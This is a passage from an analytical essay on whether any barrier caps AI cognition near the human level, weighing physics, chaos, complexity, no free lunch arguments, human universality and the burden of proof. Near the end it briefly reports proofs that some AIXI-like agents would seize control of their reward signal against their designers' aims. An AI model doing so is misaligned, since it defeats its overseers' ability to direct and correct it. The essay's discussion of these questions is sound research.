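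These limits refute the claim that the known laws of physics cap computation near the human level, but we can infer very little from them about what people could build. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach the limits, however ingenious designers become. Almost all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its parts, where it can't be used for computing.

Thinking also doesn't necessarily improve in proportion to the number of operations. With 10³⁷ times as much computing, a chess player who examines all 30 or so legal moves at each turn could look only 25 moves further ahead, counting both sides' moves.

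### The limits of practical hardware

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that practical limits will stop us long before physical ones do. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers takes this approach in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He thinks discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, often neglect "the physical reality of computation".

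Cannell's figures show why that reality matters. Suppose a model has as many connections as a brain, so that the chip has to read 10¹⁵ bits from memory for each cycle of thought, and that the memory is three centimetres away. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, one cycle costs

10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 3,000 joules,

so a hundred cycles a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids most of this because its synapses both store the strengths of connections and use them, which leaves about 10,000 times less data to move. The critics of Cannell's theory of wires can accept this calculation, since real chips have wires about as costly as he assumes.

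Cannell cites estimates that shrinking transistors further could fit about a hundred times as many into the same space, but would make chips only about three times as energy-efficient. If progress in AI depends on each generation of chips doing far more work per joule, it may slow well before chips reach a limit set by physics.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* draws the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computations would need far more energy than our civilisation can supply. It calls such a system technologically impossible with present-day semiconductors, but not impossible in principle.

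These arguments depend on how much computation superhuman thinking would take, and estimates vary enormously. According to *Information Thermodynamics*, the supercomputer behind a "realistic" simulation in the Blue Brain Project, which modelled brain tissue in detail, drew about 400 kilowatts, at least 20,000 times as much as a human brain. Estimates that assume a thinking machine must copy biology in that detail will put its power use very high, but a machine may not need to copy every feature of a neuron. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* acknowledges that expressing what a nervous system does in the units used for computers is hard and perhaps misleading.

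Engineers can also reduce the energy needed to move data. If a thousand copies of a mind share each reading of the memory, the 300 kilowatts in the example fall to 300 watts per copy. Engineers can also put memory and processors closer together, as they are in the brain. The brain does human-level thinking on 20 watts, so if today's chips can't do it on similarly little power, the obstacle is how people build chips. That is still a serious obstacle for predictions of superhuman AI within a few years, because new kinds of hardware take time to develop.

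## Do complexity, unpredictability or universality set a ceiling near the human level?

Physical limits are far above what the brain can do, but sceptics expect a ceiling for other reasons. Some say the world is too unpredictable for a better mind to gain much, or that too many problems are hard for any computer. Others say humans can already understand everything that can be understood. For any of these arguments to support a ceiling near the human level, sceptics have to show both that a limit exists and that humans are close to it. It is often easy to prove that a limit exists, but the claim that humans are close to it usually gets much less attention.

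### Forecasting in a chaotic world

The AI researcher Monica Anderson and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argue that unpredictability limits intelligence. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Lawrence says that beyond a certain time frame things become "too misty to compute any more", and that more computing power doesn't help.

The mathematics of chaos supports them. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the present with an error *e*, and errors double every *T* days, the error after *t* days is *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, which happens after

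*t* = *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

The range of the forecast therefore grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' accuracy. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about twenty days, or ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

By this formula, a better measurement always lengthens the forecast. It may add less time in the real atmosphere, because small features such as gusts change much faster than large ones such as storms, and errors spread from small features to large ones. Suppose an error in features 500 kilometres across takes five days to spoil the forecast for features 1,000 kilometres across. An error at 250 kilometres takes two and a half days to reach 500, and each further halving of the size halves the time. The forecast then lasts at most 5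 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days, however fine the measurements. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error growth the "real" butterfly effect.

Meteorologists usually put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. Some more recent simulations give 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

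Vonich and Hakim looked for skill beyond that horizon with GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the model's forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of these times, they fitted the forecast over 32 days. Those forecasts retained some skill for 33 days and useful skill for 27.5.

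However, Vonich and Hakim could find these starting conditions only because they already knew what the weather had done. Some of the adjustments also seem to have corrected GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another learned model, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They still conclude that starting conditions exist from which a forecast can follow the real weather for a month, and they suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

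Learned weather models lack the butterfly effect, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast features. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. In the version with 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, more as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Models trained without features such as gusts can't show how much those features matter, so their slow error growth is poor evidence about the atmosphere. This doesn't refute Vonich and Hakim, who checked their forecasts against the record of real weather.

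If weather can be predicted at most two weeks ahead, our civilisation may already be within a factor of two of the ceiling. Forecasts from the best models are useful for more than nine days, so a superhuman forecaster could add less than a week. That makes weather one of the best cases for the sceptic. But a person who has only the sky to look at is far below the ceiling, and people extended the forecast with satellites, theory and computers, without any change in their brains.

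### What human experts can and can't predict

Sotala replies to Anderson and Lawrence that prediction has limits, but that humans aren't necessarily close to them. He bases his reply on research into human expertise. The psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which experienced people perform well, including test pilots, chess masters and weather forecasters, and others in which they perform badly, including parole officers, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Feedback explains much of the difference. A weather forecaster soon finds out whether she was right and then faces the same task again, but an intelligence analyst may never find out. Experts can therefore do badly at a task that can be done well, because they have had no chance to learn it.

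Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, even though the atmosphere was no more chaotic then than it is now.

Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a given date. The most successful participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. In a chaotic system whose errors double every two days, predicting 200 days further ahead would require measurements about 10³⁰ times as accurate. At least some superforecasters achieved their results with a few hours' work a day. Most of the avoidable error on these questions evidently came from the forecasters rather than from chaos in the world.

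This evidence has limits too. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task is impossible. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Superforecasters are also human, so their success shows that ordinary people fall short of the limit, but not that the best people do.

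Sotala argues that machines could beat even the best people, citing Klein's finding that human mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts could name only two factors and built no simulation. Sotala expects a machine with a larger working memory to build far more detailed simulations. This is plausible, but extra factors help only if the machine has learned how they interact, which again requires feedback.

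Lawrence also moves too quickly from a limit on prediction to a limit on intelligent decisions. Nobody can predict the next card in a fair game of poker, yet good players reliably win money from bad ones. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet can't foresee any single result, but has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 99.9% chance after 1,000. People can also make prediction less necessary, for example by building a flood wall that protects a town whichever year the river rises.

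### Problems that are hard for every computer

The work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that no computer can handle large cases by brute force. A standard example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. With the best known method that always finds the shortest route, each extra city roughly doubles the time needed. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore handle only about ten more cities. Most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this kind of growth, though nobody has proved it.

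Such results describe the worst case, the hardest lists anyone could write down. Real lists often have patterns that make them easier. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Their program didn't need to examine most of the possible routes. If each added point had doubled the work, the problem would have been hopeless.

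Unless the brain does something that no computer can do, the same results apply to people, who have far less speed and memory to deal with the growth in difficulty. A reader of the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* asked in a comment how a superhuman machine could get around the proven minimum number of operations for sorting a list. Neither a machine nor a person could. Sorting a million names by comparing them in pairs requires about 20 million comparisons. At one comparison a second, a person would need about 230 days, while a laptop takes less than a second.

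Hardness results count against the idea that a better mind could solve any problem. They also give one clear example of humans at a ceiling, because a fixed amount of noisy data contains only so much information. Distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes roughly 10,000 tosses. Nobody can do it reliably with 100, however clever they are, and a competent statistician already extracts all the information in the tosses. A cleverer investigator would need other evidence to do better, for example from weighing the coin.

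### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems for search and optimisation. They proved that all search methods that never repeat a guess, including random search, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, treats the result as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Mind Matters quotes the passage in *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*.

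The theorem depends on the equal weights. Suppose a coin has landed heads ten times in a row and we want to predict the next toss. Exactly two sequences of eleven tosses begin with ten heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If every sequence is equally likely, the next toss is as likely to be heads as tails. The same would be true after a thousand heads, so nobody in such a world could learn anything from experience.

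MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) contrasts this with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that the coin has some fixed tendency to land heads, and that every tendency from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is then

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

After ten heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads an 11/12, or 92%, chance on the next flip. The rule does well with any coin that has a steady bias, while a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does well only with a coin that has that bias. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads and tails alternate will expect them to keep alternating, which Laplace's rule can't do. MIRI concludes that some methods are more general than others in a world with regularities, like ours.

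Averaged over all possible problems, humans, octopuses and random guessing all perform at the same ceiling. The theorem therefore can't explain why people can do so much that octopuses can't, and it gives no reason to doubt that something could do much more than people.

### Trade-offs in evolved minds

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes a looser "no free lunch" principle for both evolution and intelligence. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, because adaptations that help in one place hurt in another. Hoel thinks a mind that improves at one thing likewise gets worse at something else, and he cites savants, who are brilliant at some tasks and severely limited at others. He also expects specialised AI systems to outcompete any general one.

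The comparison with organisms is good, and the principle is probably true of any mind that wastes nothing. But a mind with waste to remove can get better at one thing without getting worse at another, just as a hiker with stones in his rucksack can make room for a tent without leaving useful equipment behind. Hoel therefore needs to show that the human mind has no waste left to remove.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Hoel and to Kevin Kelly, argues that there is plenty of room above the human level. Evolution made brains meet many demands that a machine would not face, and some of our biases may help us get on with other people while making us less accurate. The reply also notes that psychologists usually find that people who are better at one kind of mental task are better at others too. If trade-offs between abilities were the main constraint,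 we would expect people with better memories to be worse at reasoning. Some savants also seem to have no weakness that offsets their exceptional ability.

The correlation is evidence that most people are below the limit, since some of them are better than others at nearly everything. It is weaker evidence about the most capable people, who may face real trade-offs. The reply's argument about what evolution selected for applies to them too, so there is probably room for improvement, but the argument doesn't show how much.

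The reply suggests that human civilisation comes fairly close to being an organism that thrives everywhere. Tardigrades, microscopic animals famous for their hardiness, may survive disasters that would kill us all, but people could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to, and tardigrades could not do the same to us. People handle different environments by making tools for each one instead of adapting their bodies to all of them. A general AI could likewise contain its own specialised systems, as a phone does, so specialists need not outcompete it.

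Hoel's principle may still describe the abilities of real systems well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to combine superhuman insight with surprising errors even within a single domain. This would count against the claim that machines will be better at everything, but it leaves open how many tasks they will do better than humans.

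### Is the environment the bottleneck?

Chollet's main argument, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that our environment, not our brain, is the bottleneck to our intelligence, as he puts it in a summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He thinks most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in tools, institutions and culture. On this view, a better brain in the same environment would achieve little more.

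Chollet supports this with IQ scores. People who score 130 do better in life on average than people who score 70, but he sees no evidence that a score of 170 makes anyone more likely to have a great impact than a score of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, scored 124. Chollet estimates that about 50,000 living people score 170 or more, and asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

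These examples prove little, because high scores are rare. About 9% of people score at least 120. That is over 700 million people, nearly 15,000 times as many as in Chollet's top group. Even if each member of the top group were a hundred times as likely to make a great discovery, the larger group would still make almost 150 great discoveries for every one made by the top group. We would therefore expect to find famous scientists with scores in the 120s whether or not higher intelligence helps.

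Chollet also cites children who grow up without human culture and never acquire language. MIRI replies that human children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could manage without them. The brain's dependence on culture therefore isn't evidence of how much of our ability culture supplies. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero as a machine that needed less human culture. The original AlphaGo first trained on a huge collection of human games, but AlphaGo Zero was given none and surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself.

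Go is a favourable example for MIRI. Its rules are the whole environment, so a computer can play millions of games against itself, but finding out whether a drug works means waiting to see how patients respond. Chollet is right that in much of science, a brilliant mind without a laboratory would soon run out of things to learn.

But the environment doesn't limit machines at the human level in particular. Builders can give a machine the books, instruments and colleagues that a human scientist has. If human intelligence comes mostly from culture, a million machines that share what they learn could develop a better culture than ours. Chollet describes civilisation as a system that has long been improving itself, and he expects it to continue at a roughly linear pace. His argument is therefore mainly about how fast intelligence can grow, and doesn't identify a level where growth must stop.

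Another of his arguments does seem to concern the level that intelligence can reach. He says that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Somebody could have made the same argument about aeroplanes in 1902. A long record of failure is good evidence that a task isn't easy, but most of those billions of people never tried to design such an intelligence, and none of them had a computer until the twentieth century.

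### Can humans understand everything?

David Deutsch, who rejects the principle of mediocrity, also denies that any mind could be better than ours in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and that we can use technology to increase our own.

Part of Deutsch's argument comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper can follow the same steps, and so could in principle compute by hand anything a machine can. Deutsch goes further and holds that people can also create and understand any explanation. He thinks believing that other minds could understand something we never could is no better than believing in the supernatural.

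A person is universal in one sense: they could in principle follow the steps of any program, though they might be far too slow in practice. If a language model needs ten billion calculations to produce a word, a person doing one calculation a second would need 317 years to produce the same word, and wouldn't need to understand what it meant. A patient ten-year-old can follow the steps of a program as well as a professor can, so universality in this sense doesn't even distinguish between people of very different abilities.

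Learning also takes time. Suppose the shortest account of how some disease works filled a million books. Someone reading one a day would need about 2,700 years to finish and would by then have forgotten most of them. Deutsch could reply that people might extend their lives and memories. They may, but the comparison would then be between machines and people greatly improved by technology, and he has accepted that such minds can outperform present ones.

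Being able to hold an explanation also doesn't mean being able to find it. A typewriter can be used to type a proof of any provable theorem, but it can't discover one. Deutsch would say that people can because they are creative. But one creative mind might find the right idea in a week and another in a thousand years, and that difference matters more than the fact that both would eventually find it.

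If Deutsch is right, no machine could have thoughts that are in principle beyond human understanding, which rules out the most extreme form of quality superintelligence. Machines could still outperform every human at most tasks.

The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue that human understanding has limits. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for instance, can't grasp the idea of an electron, and he thinks humans may be unable to grasp how the brain produces consciousness. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we may be able to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond our abilities. He compares us to rats, which can learn to run many mazes but not one that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

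Humans evolved as rats did, so it would be surprising if our minds had no such gaps. But examples are hard to confirm, since a question we can never answer looks like one we haven't answered yet. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals is misleading because monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, whereas we understand the questions that McGinn says we can't answer. This is a fair reply for those questions, but there may be others that we can't ask.

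Cognitive closure would put a ceiling on human minds only. If the gaps in our understanding come from our particular biology, closure is a reason to expect that a different kind of mind could grasp things we can't, just as we grasp prime numbers and rats don't. To extend the ceiling to artificial minds, a sceptic would have to argue that every mind people could build must share our gaps. The most promising argument for this is that people who can't understand something also can't build a machine that does. However, this resembles the principle that nobody can make a thing greater than its maker, and Go programs that play better than their makers are a counterexample to that principle.

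### Does intelligence have a maximum?

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* approaches the question through a formal definition. On the scale whose top belongs to the ideal agent AIXI, an agent's score is

Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*,

where the sum runs over all the environments that a computer could simulate. *V* is how well the agent can expect to do in an environment, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that simulates that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score more than 1, and intelligence in this sense has an upper bound.

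The formula also avoids the no free lunch theorem because it gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An agent that looks for simple patterns therefore does better than one that guesses.

We can't place humans on this scale without choosing a programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language and Hutter's definition doesn't specify one. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that seems stupid, there is a language in which it scores almost the maximum. Somebody who wants to show that humans are near the top can therefore choose a language that puts them there, and an opponent can choose another. We can prove that a maximum exists, but we can't say how far humans are from it until we decide which environments matter.

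In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet defines intelligence as a "conversion ratio", or how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. According to Towell, Chollet thinks the human ball is already quite round, and that people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect recall, from external tools.

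Towell replies with the argument from working memory: a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't help anyone think about them all at once. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts affect one another. People struggled with it for decades before the program AlphaFold succeeded. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that people made. But if such tools count as part of human intelligence, they have already extended it far beyond what a brain can do alone, and the comparison with a ball gives no reason why better tools couldn't extend it further.

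It is also hard to check how round the ball is, meaning how close people come to learning perfectly. Towell's standard of perfect roundness is Solomonoff induction, an ideal learning method that considers every program that might have produced the data, and no computer can carry it out. For a few simple tasks, though, statisticians can work out what the best possible learner would do. One is predicting the flips of a coin of unknown bias. Under Laplace's assumptions, his one-line formula is optimal, and people who expect tails because the coin has just landed heads five times do worse.

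## Does the absence of a known barrier count as evidence, and do weak arguments add up?

Apart from a few tasks, neither unpredictability nor complexity nor the universality of human thought puts a ceiling near the human level. Shah and colleagues also looked for such a ceiling when they set out Google DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption in April 2025. The assumption is that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable human at it. In support, they say that AI already beats people at some tasks, such as chess and predicting protein structures, that AI systems are becoming more general, and that they themselves know of no principled argument that progress will stop at the human level. Their main evidence for the last claim, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they searched for such an argument and found none.

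The claim that there is probably no barrier to superhuman cognition because we know of none is an argument from ignorance. People use such arguments sensibly every day, though logic textbooks often list them as fallacies. Someone who sees no milk in the fridge can conclude that there is none, because she would have seen it, but she can't rule out bacteria, which are too small to see.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

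Let *b* be the probability of a barrier before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would find a barrier if there were one. Assume also that nobody finds a barrier that doesn't exist. The search can then fail because it missed a real barrier, which has probability *b*(1 − *d*), or because there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − *b*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a barrier after an unsuccessful search is

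*b*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)].

Suppose we start with a 30% probability that a barrier exists, and a search finds none. If the search had a 50% chance of finding an existing barrier, the probability falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 0.27 ÷ 0.97, or about 28%, so we have learned almost nothing.

| Chance that the search would find a real barrier | Probability of a barrier afterwards, starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
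|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 57% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 4% | 13% |

The starting figures are only illustrations, and the search can't tell us which of them to use.

The chance of finding a barrier depends on what kind of barrier it is. A law of nature that capped all thinking near the human level would be very general, and sceptics have good reason to look for one, so their failure to find it is fairly good evidence against it. This evidence is not conclusive. People had studied logic for over two thousand years before Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that there are limits to what formal systems can prove. Mathematicians first needed a precise idea of a formal system, and we have no equally precise theory of intelligence.

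Practical barriers are much harder to find in advance. Engineers might run out of useful training data, or discover that their methods only reproduce what people can already do. They would probably learn this by trying, so a search for principled arguments is unlikely to reveal it. But the DeepMind assumption that progress will in fact continue requires that there be no practical barrier either. Shah and colleagues have some other evidence against such a barrier, since AI has improved as developers used more computing power, and developers can still add more.

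A searcher also has to recognise a barrier when she sees one. If she has a 70% chance of finding the right argument and a 70% chance of accepting it once found, her search has a 49% chance of success. More searchers help if they look in different places. If two independent searches, each with a 50% chance of finding a barrier that exists, both find nothing, a 30% probability that there is a barrier falls to about 10%. Two people who read the same papers and share the same opinions provide about as much evidence as one.

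Such a search might find Benthall's (2015) argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper* about prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system could predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or obtaining better data. But perfectly accurate calculations can't be improved, and hardware limits speed. The system also can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without data, which it has to get from the world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own program.

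These limits are real, but none of them lies at the human level. People calculate slowly and inexactly, and builders can give a machine faster hardware and more data than any person has. Benthall argues against an explosive increase in intelligence and doesn't consider his argument decisive even on that point, so it doesn't contradict the claim by Shah and colleagues.

Sceptics argue from ignorance too. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments that we needn't worry about advanced AI because nobody understands intelligence or sees a clear path to it from present systems. But inventors often can't see the path to an invention until shortly before they find it. Shah and colleagues mention the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed as "moonshine" the idea that nuclear reactions could be a potent source of energy. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain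 reaction within days.

### From possible to feasible

AI Impacts also argues from ignorance when it infers that people can build superhuman AI from the claim that such AI is physically possible. It considers only two possible obstacles, finds that neither applies, and concludes that possibility strongly suggests feasibility "in the absence of other evident defeaters". The reliability of this inference depends on how complete the list of obstacles is.

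Its two examples of obstacles, repeating ten minutes of Niagara Falls and finding an input that matches a given hash, both demand an exact result. Only one arrangement of the water will do, and hardly any of the possible inputs match the hash. Building a superhuman mind doesn't require an exact result, since any system that performs well enough will do.

Secure hash functions also give no sign that a guess is getting closer, because they are designed so that a nearly correct input produces an output nothing like the right one. A thief may need ten billion attempts to open a safe with a ten-digit code if it gives no sign until all ten digits are right, but at most a hundred if it clicks at each correct digit. Training an AI system is like opening the safe that clicks, as long as small improvements to the system produce small improvements in its score.

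However, small improvements may lead to a dead end, as in Chalmers's suggestion that humans are at a local peak. There must also be a way to score the results. In Go, the rules determine who won, however good the players are. But people grading an economic policy may be unable to tell an excellent one from one that merely sounds good.

Shah and colleagues point out that AI developers need an accurate signal of whether a system's actions are good, and that supervision becomes harder as the system surpasses its supervisors. They treat this as a safety problem and hope AI can help with the supervision. This difficulty, which isn't on AI Impacts' list, might also be an obstacle to making AI much better than people at tasks only people can grade. It would matter less in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, or in sciences where experiments give quick results.

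### Designing what nobody can build yet

Sometimes we can show that something is feasible from what we know, without relying on our failure to find an obstacle. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* explains that a design of this kind leads to an understanding of what future manufacturers could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

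Drexler's example is the space rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him as saying that early in the twentieth century the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood, but nobody had the engineering and metalworking skills to build large spacecraft. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of spaceflight, had worked out that

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

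Reaching orbit takes a speed gain of roughly 10 kilometres a second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a single-stage rocket would have to start with 28 times its final mass, so 96% of its starting mass would be fuel. If two stages each provide half the gain, each needs a ratio of starting to final mass of only 5.3. The best chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of over 4 kilometres a second, so the two-stage design leaves a margin for error.

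The method depends on such margins. Drexler, as quoted by Nanotechnology Now, aims to describe "lower bounds" on what physically possible devices can do. A cautious designer tries only to show that some rocket could reach orbit, not to predict the best rocket that anyone will build.

*Theoretical Applied Science*, which uses another name for the method, excludes wormhole designs from it because the physics is too new. It also excludes breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting, because forecasters would first need a new scientific theory, and predicting one is quite different from designing a machine using existing theory.

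By this standard, the case for superhuman cognition is partly engineering and partly a prediction about science. We can calculate from known physics that electronic signals could cross a machine far faster than nerve signals cross a brain. But we have no established theory of which computations produce good scientific judgement. Brain emulation falls in between, since it requires no theory of intelligence, but its builders must know which details of a neuron they can leave out.

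Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the method to AI, though they admit that this stretches Drexler's definition. They begin with successes in other fields. In 1959 Richard Feynman argued that it was physically possible to write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Several years before anyone built a computer, Alan Turing described what computers could and couldn't do.

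For AI, Muehlhauser and Hibbard turn to mathematical models related to Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. No computer can run AIXI itself, but some versions need only finite computing power. Researchers have proved, for example, that some agents of this kind would take control of their reward signal instead of doing what their designers wanted. Such proofs show how an agent would behave if somebody built it, but not that anyone can build a powerful one. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accept that the models may never lead to useful designs.

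Even known physics doesn't always settle whether something is feasible. Drexler mainly applied his method to machines that assemble products atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that basic physical principles rule such machines out, and Open Philanthropy reports little consensus on whether they are feasible. For a superhuman mind, we don't yet have a detailed design to assess.

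### How arguments combine

People who think superhuman cognition is feasible usually have several arguments for it. If an argument needs all of its premises and they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so five premises with a probability of 90% each are all true with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 50%, when no two premises are ever false together, to 90%, when the premises are always all true or all false.

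Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss a sceptic who reasons this way about AI catastrophe, arguing that it would happen only if many things all went wrong. They reply that AI already does harm, which may be true but doesn't show that the whole chain is likely. A better reply, where it applies, is that the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false. If the probability that all five premises are true is 0.59, and the conclusion has a 50% chance of being true when they aren't, its total probability is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80%.

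Separate weak arguments for the same conclusion can add up to a strong case if they are independent. We can measure an argument's strength by how much more likely we would be to find it if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Three independent arguments, each with a strength of two, multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. They would raise a probability of 50% to 89%, or one of 10% to 47%.

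They add up to much less if they share an assumption. Suppose each of three arguments has its own premise, with a probability of 60%, and all three also need the same further premise, with a probability of 80%. The chance that at least one argument has only true premises is

0.8 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.75.

Someone who overlooked the shared premise would give each of the three arguments a 48% chance and calculate the chance that at least one succeeds as 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. Even with a hundred such arguments, the true chance couldn't exceed 80%, the probability of the shared premise.

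Many arguments for superhuman cognition overlap. The comparison between brains and birds, the claim that we are merely the first species clever enough to start a civilisation, and the list of biological constraints on the brain all assume that evolution left a lot of room for improvement in thinking, so doubt about that assumption weakens all three. The arguments from fast transistors and from the enormous physical limits on computing rely less on evolution, but both need builders to find out what to compute. The failure to find a barrier may not be a separate argument for someone who already counted it when choosing a starting probability.

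A determined advocate can find ten weak arguments for almost anything. If she would have found just as many had the conclusion been false, their number is not evidence for it. A fair count also includes the other side's arguments, and sceptics have produced several that are weak but not worthless.

### Who has the burden of proof?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and says it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or consistent with our evidence.

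He calls a claim "extraordinary" if it has a low probability before we consider the arguments for it. Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The dispute over the burden of proof is therefore a disagreement about the starting probability, and each side needs reasons for the one it chooses.

Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow as it does in one of Bostrom's models, where it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Rapid growth often slows down. A model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion. Research also tends to get harder. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research, drug companies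 won approval for over forty drugs in the 1950s but for less than one in the 2000s.

A critic can reply that harder research needn't mean slower progress if the researchers are improving too. Suppose each doubling of machine intelligence takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If a doubling also doubles the amount of research the machines can do in a month, each will take three quarters as long as the last. If it increases their research by only 20%, each will take 25% longer. So we can't tell from rising difficulty alone whether progress will speed up or slow down. This doesn't prove that there will be an explosion, since Thorstad can point to bottlenecks, such as building factories, that clever researchers can't easily remove.

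Thorstad mainly disputes how fast AI's intelligence would grow, and he is willing to grant for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know now. A machine somewhat better than the best humans at most tasks could be such a jump, and people could develop it slowly. Claiming only that such a machine is feasible requires much less proof than predicting an intelligence explosion. A sceptic who claims that the machine is impossible also has to say what would prevent it.

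### Precaution and belief

We often prepare for things we don't expect to happen, as people do when they insure their houses against fire. If a harm has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a precaution prevents a share *r* of that cost, then on average the precaution is worth its own cost *C* when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

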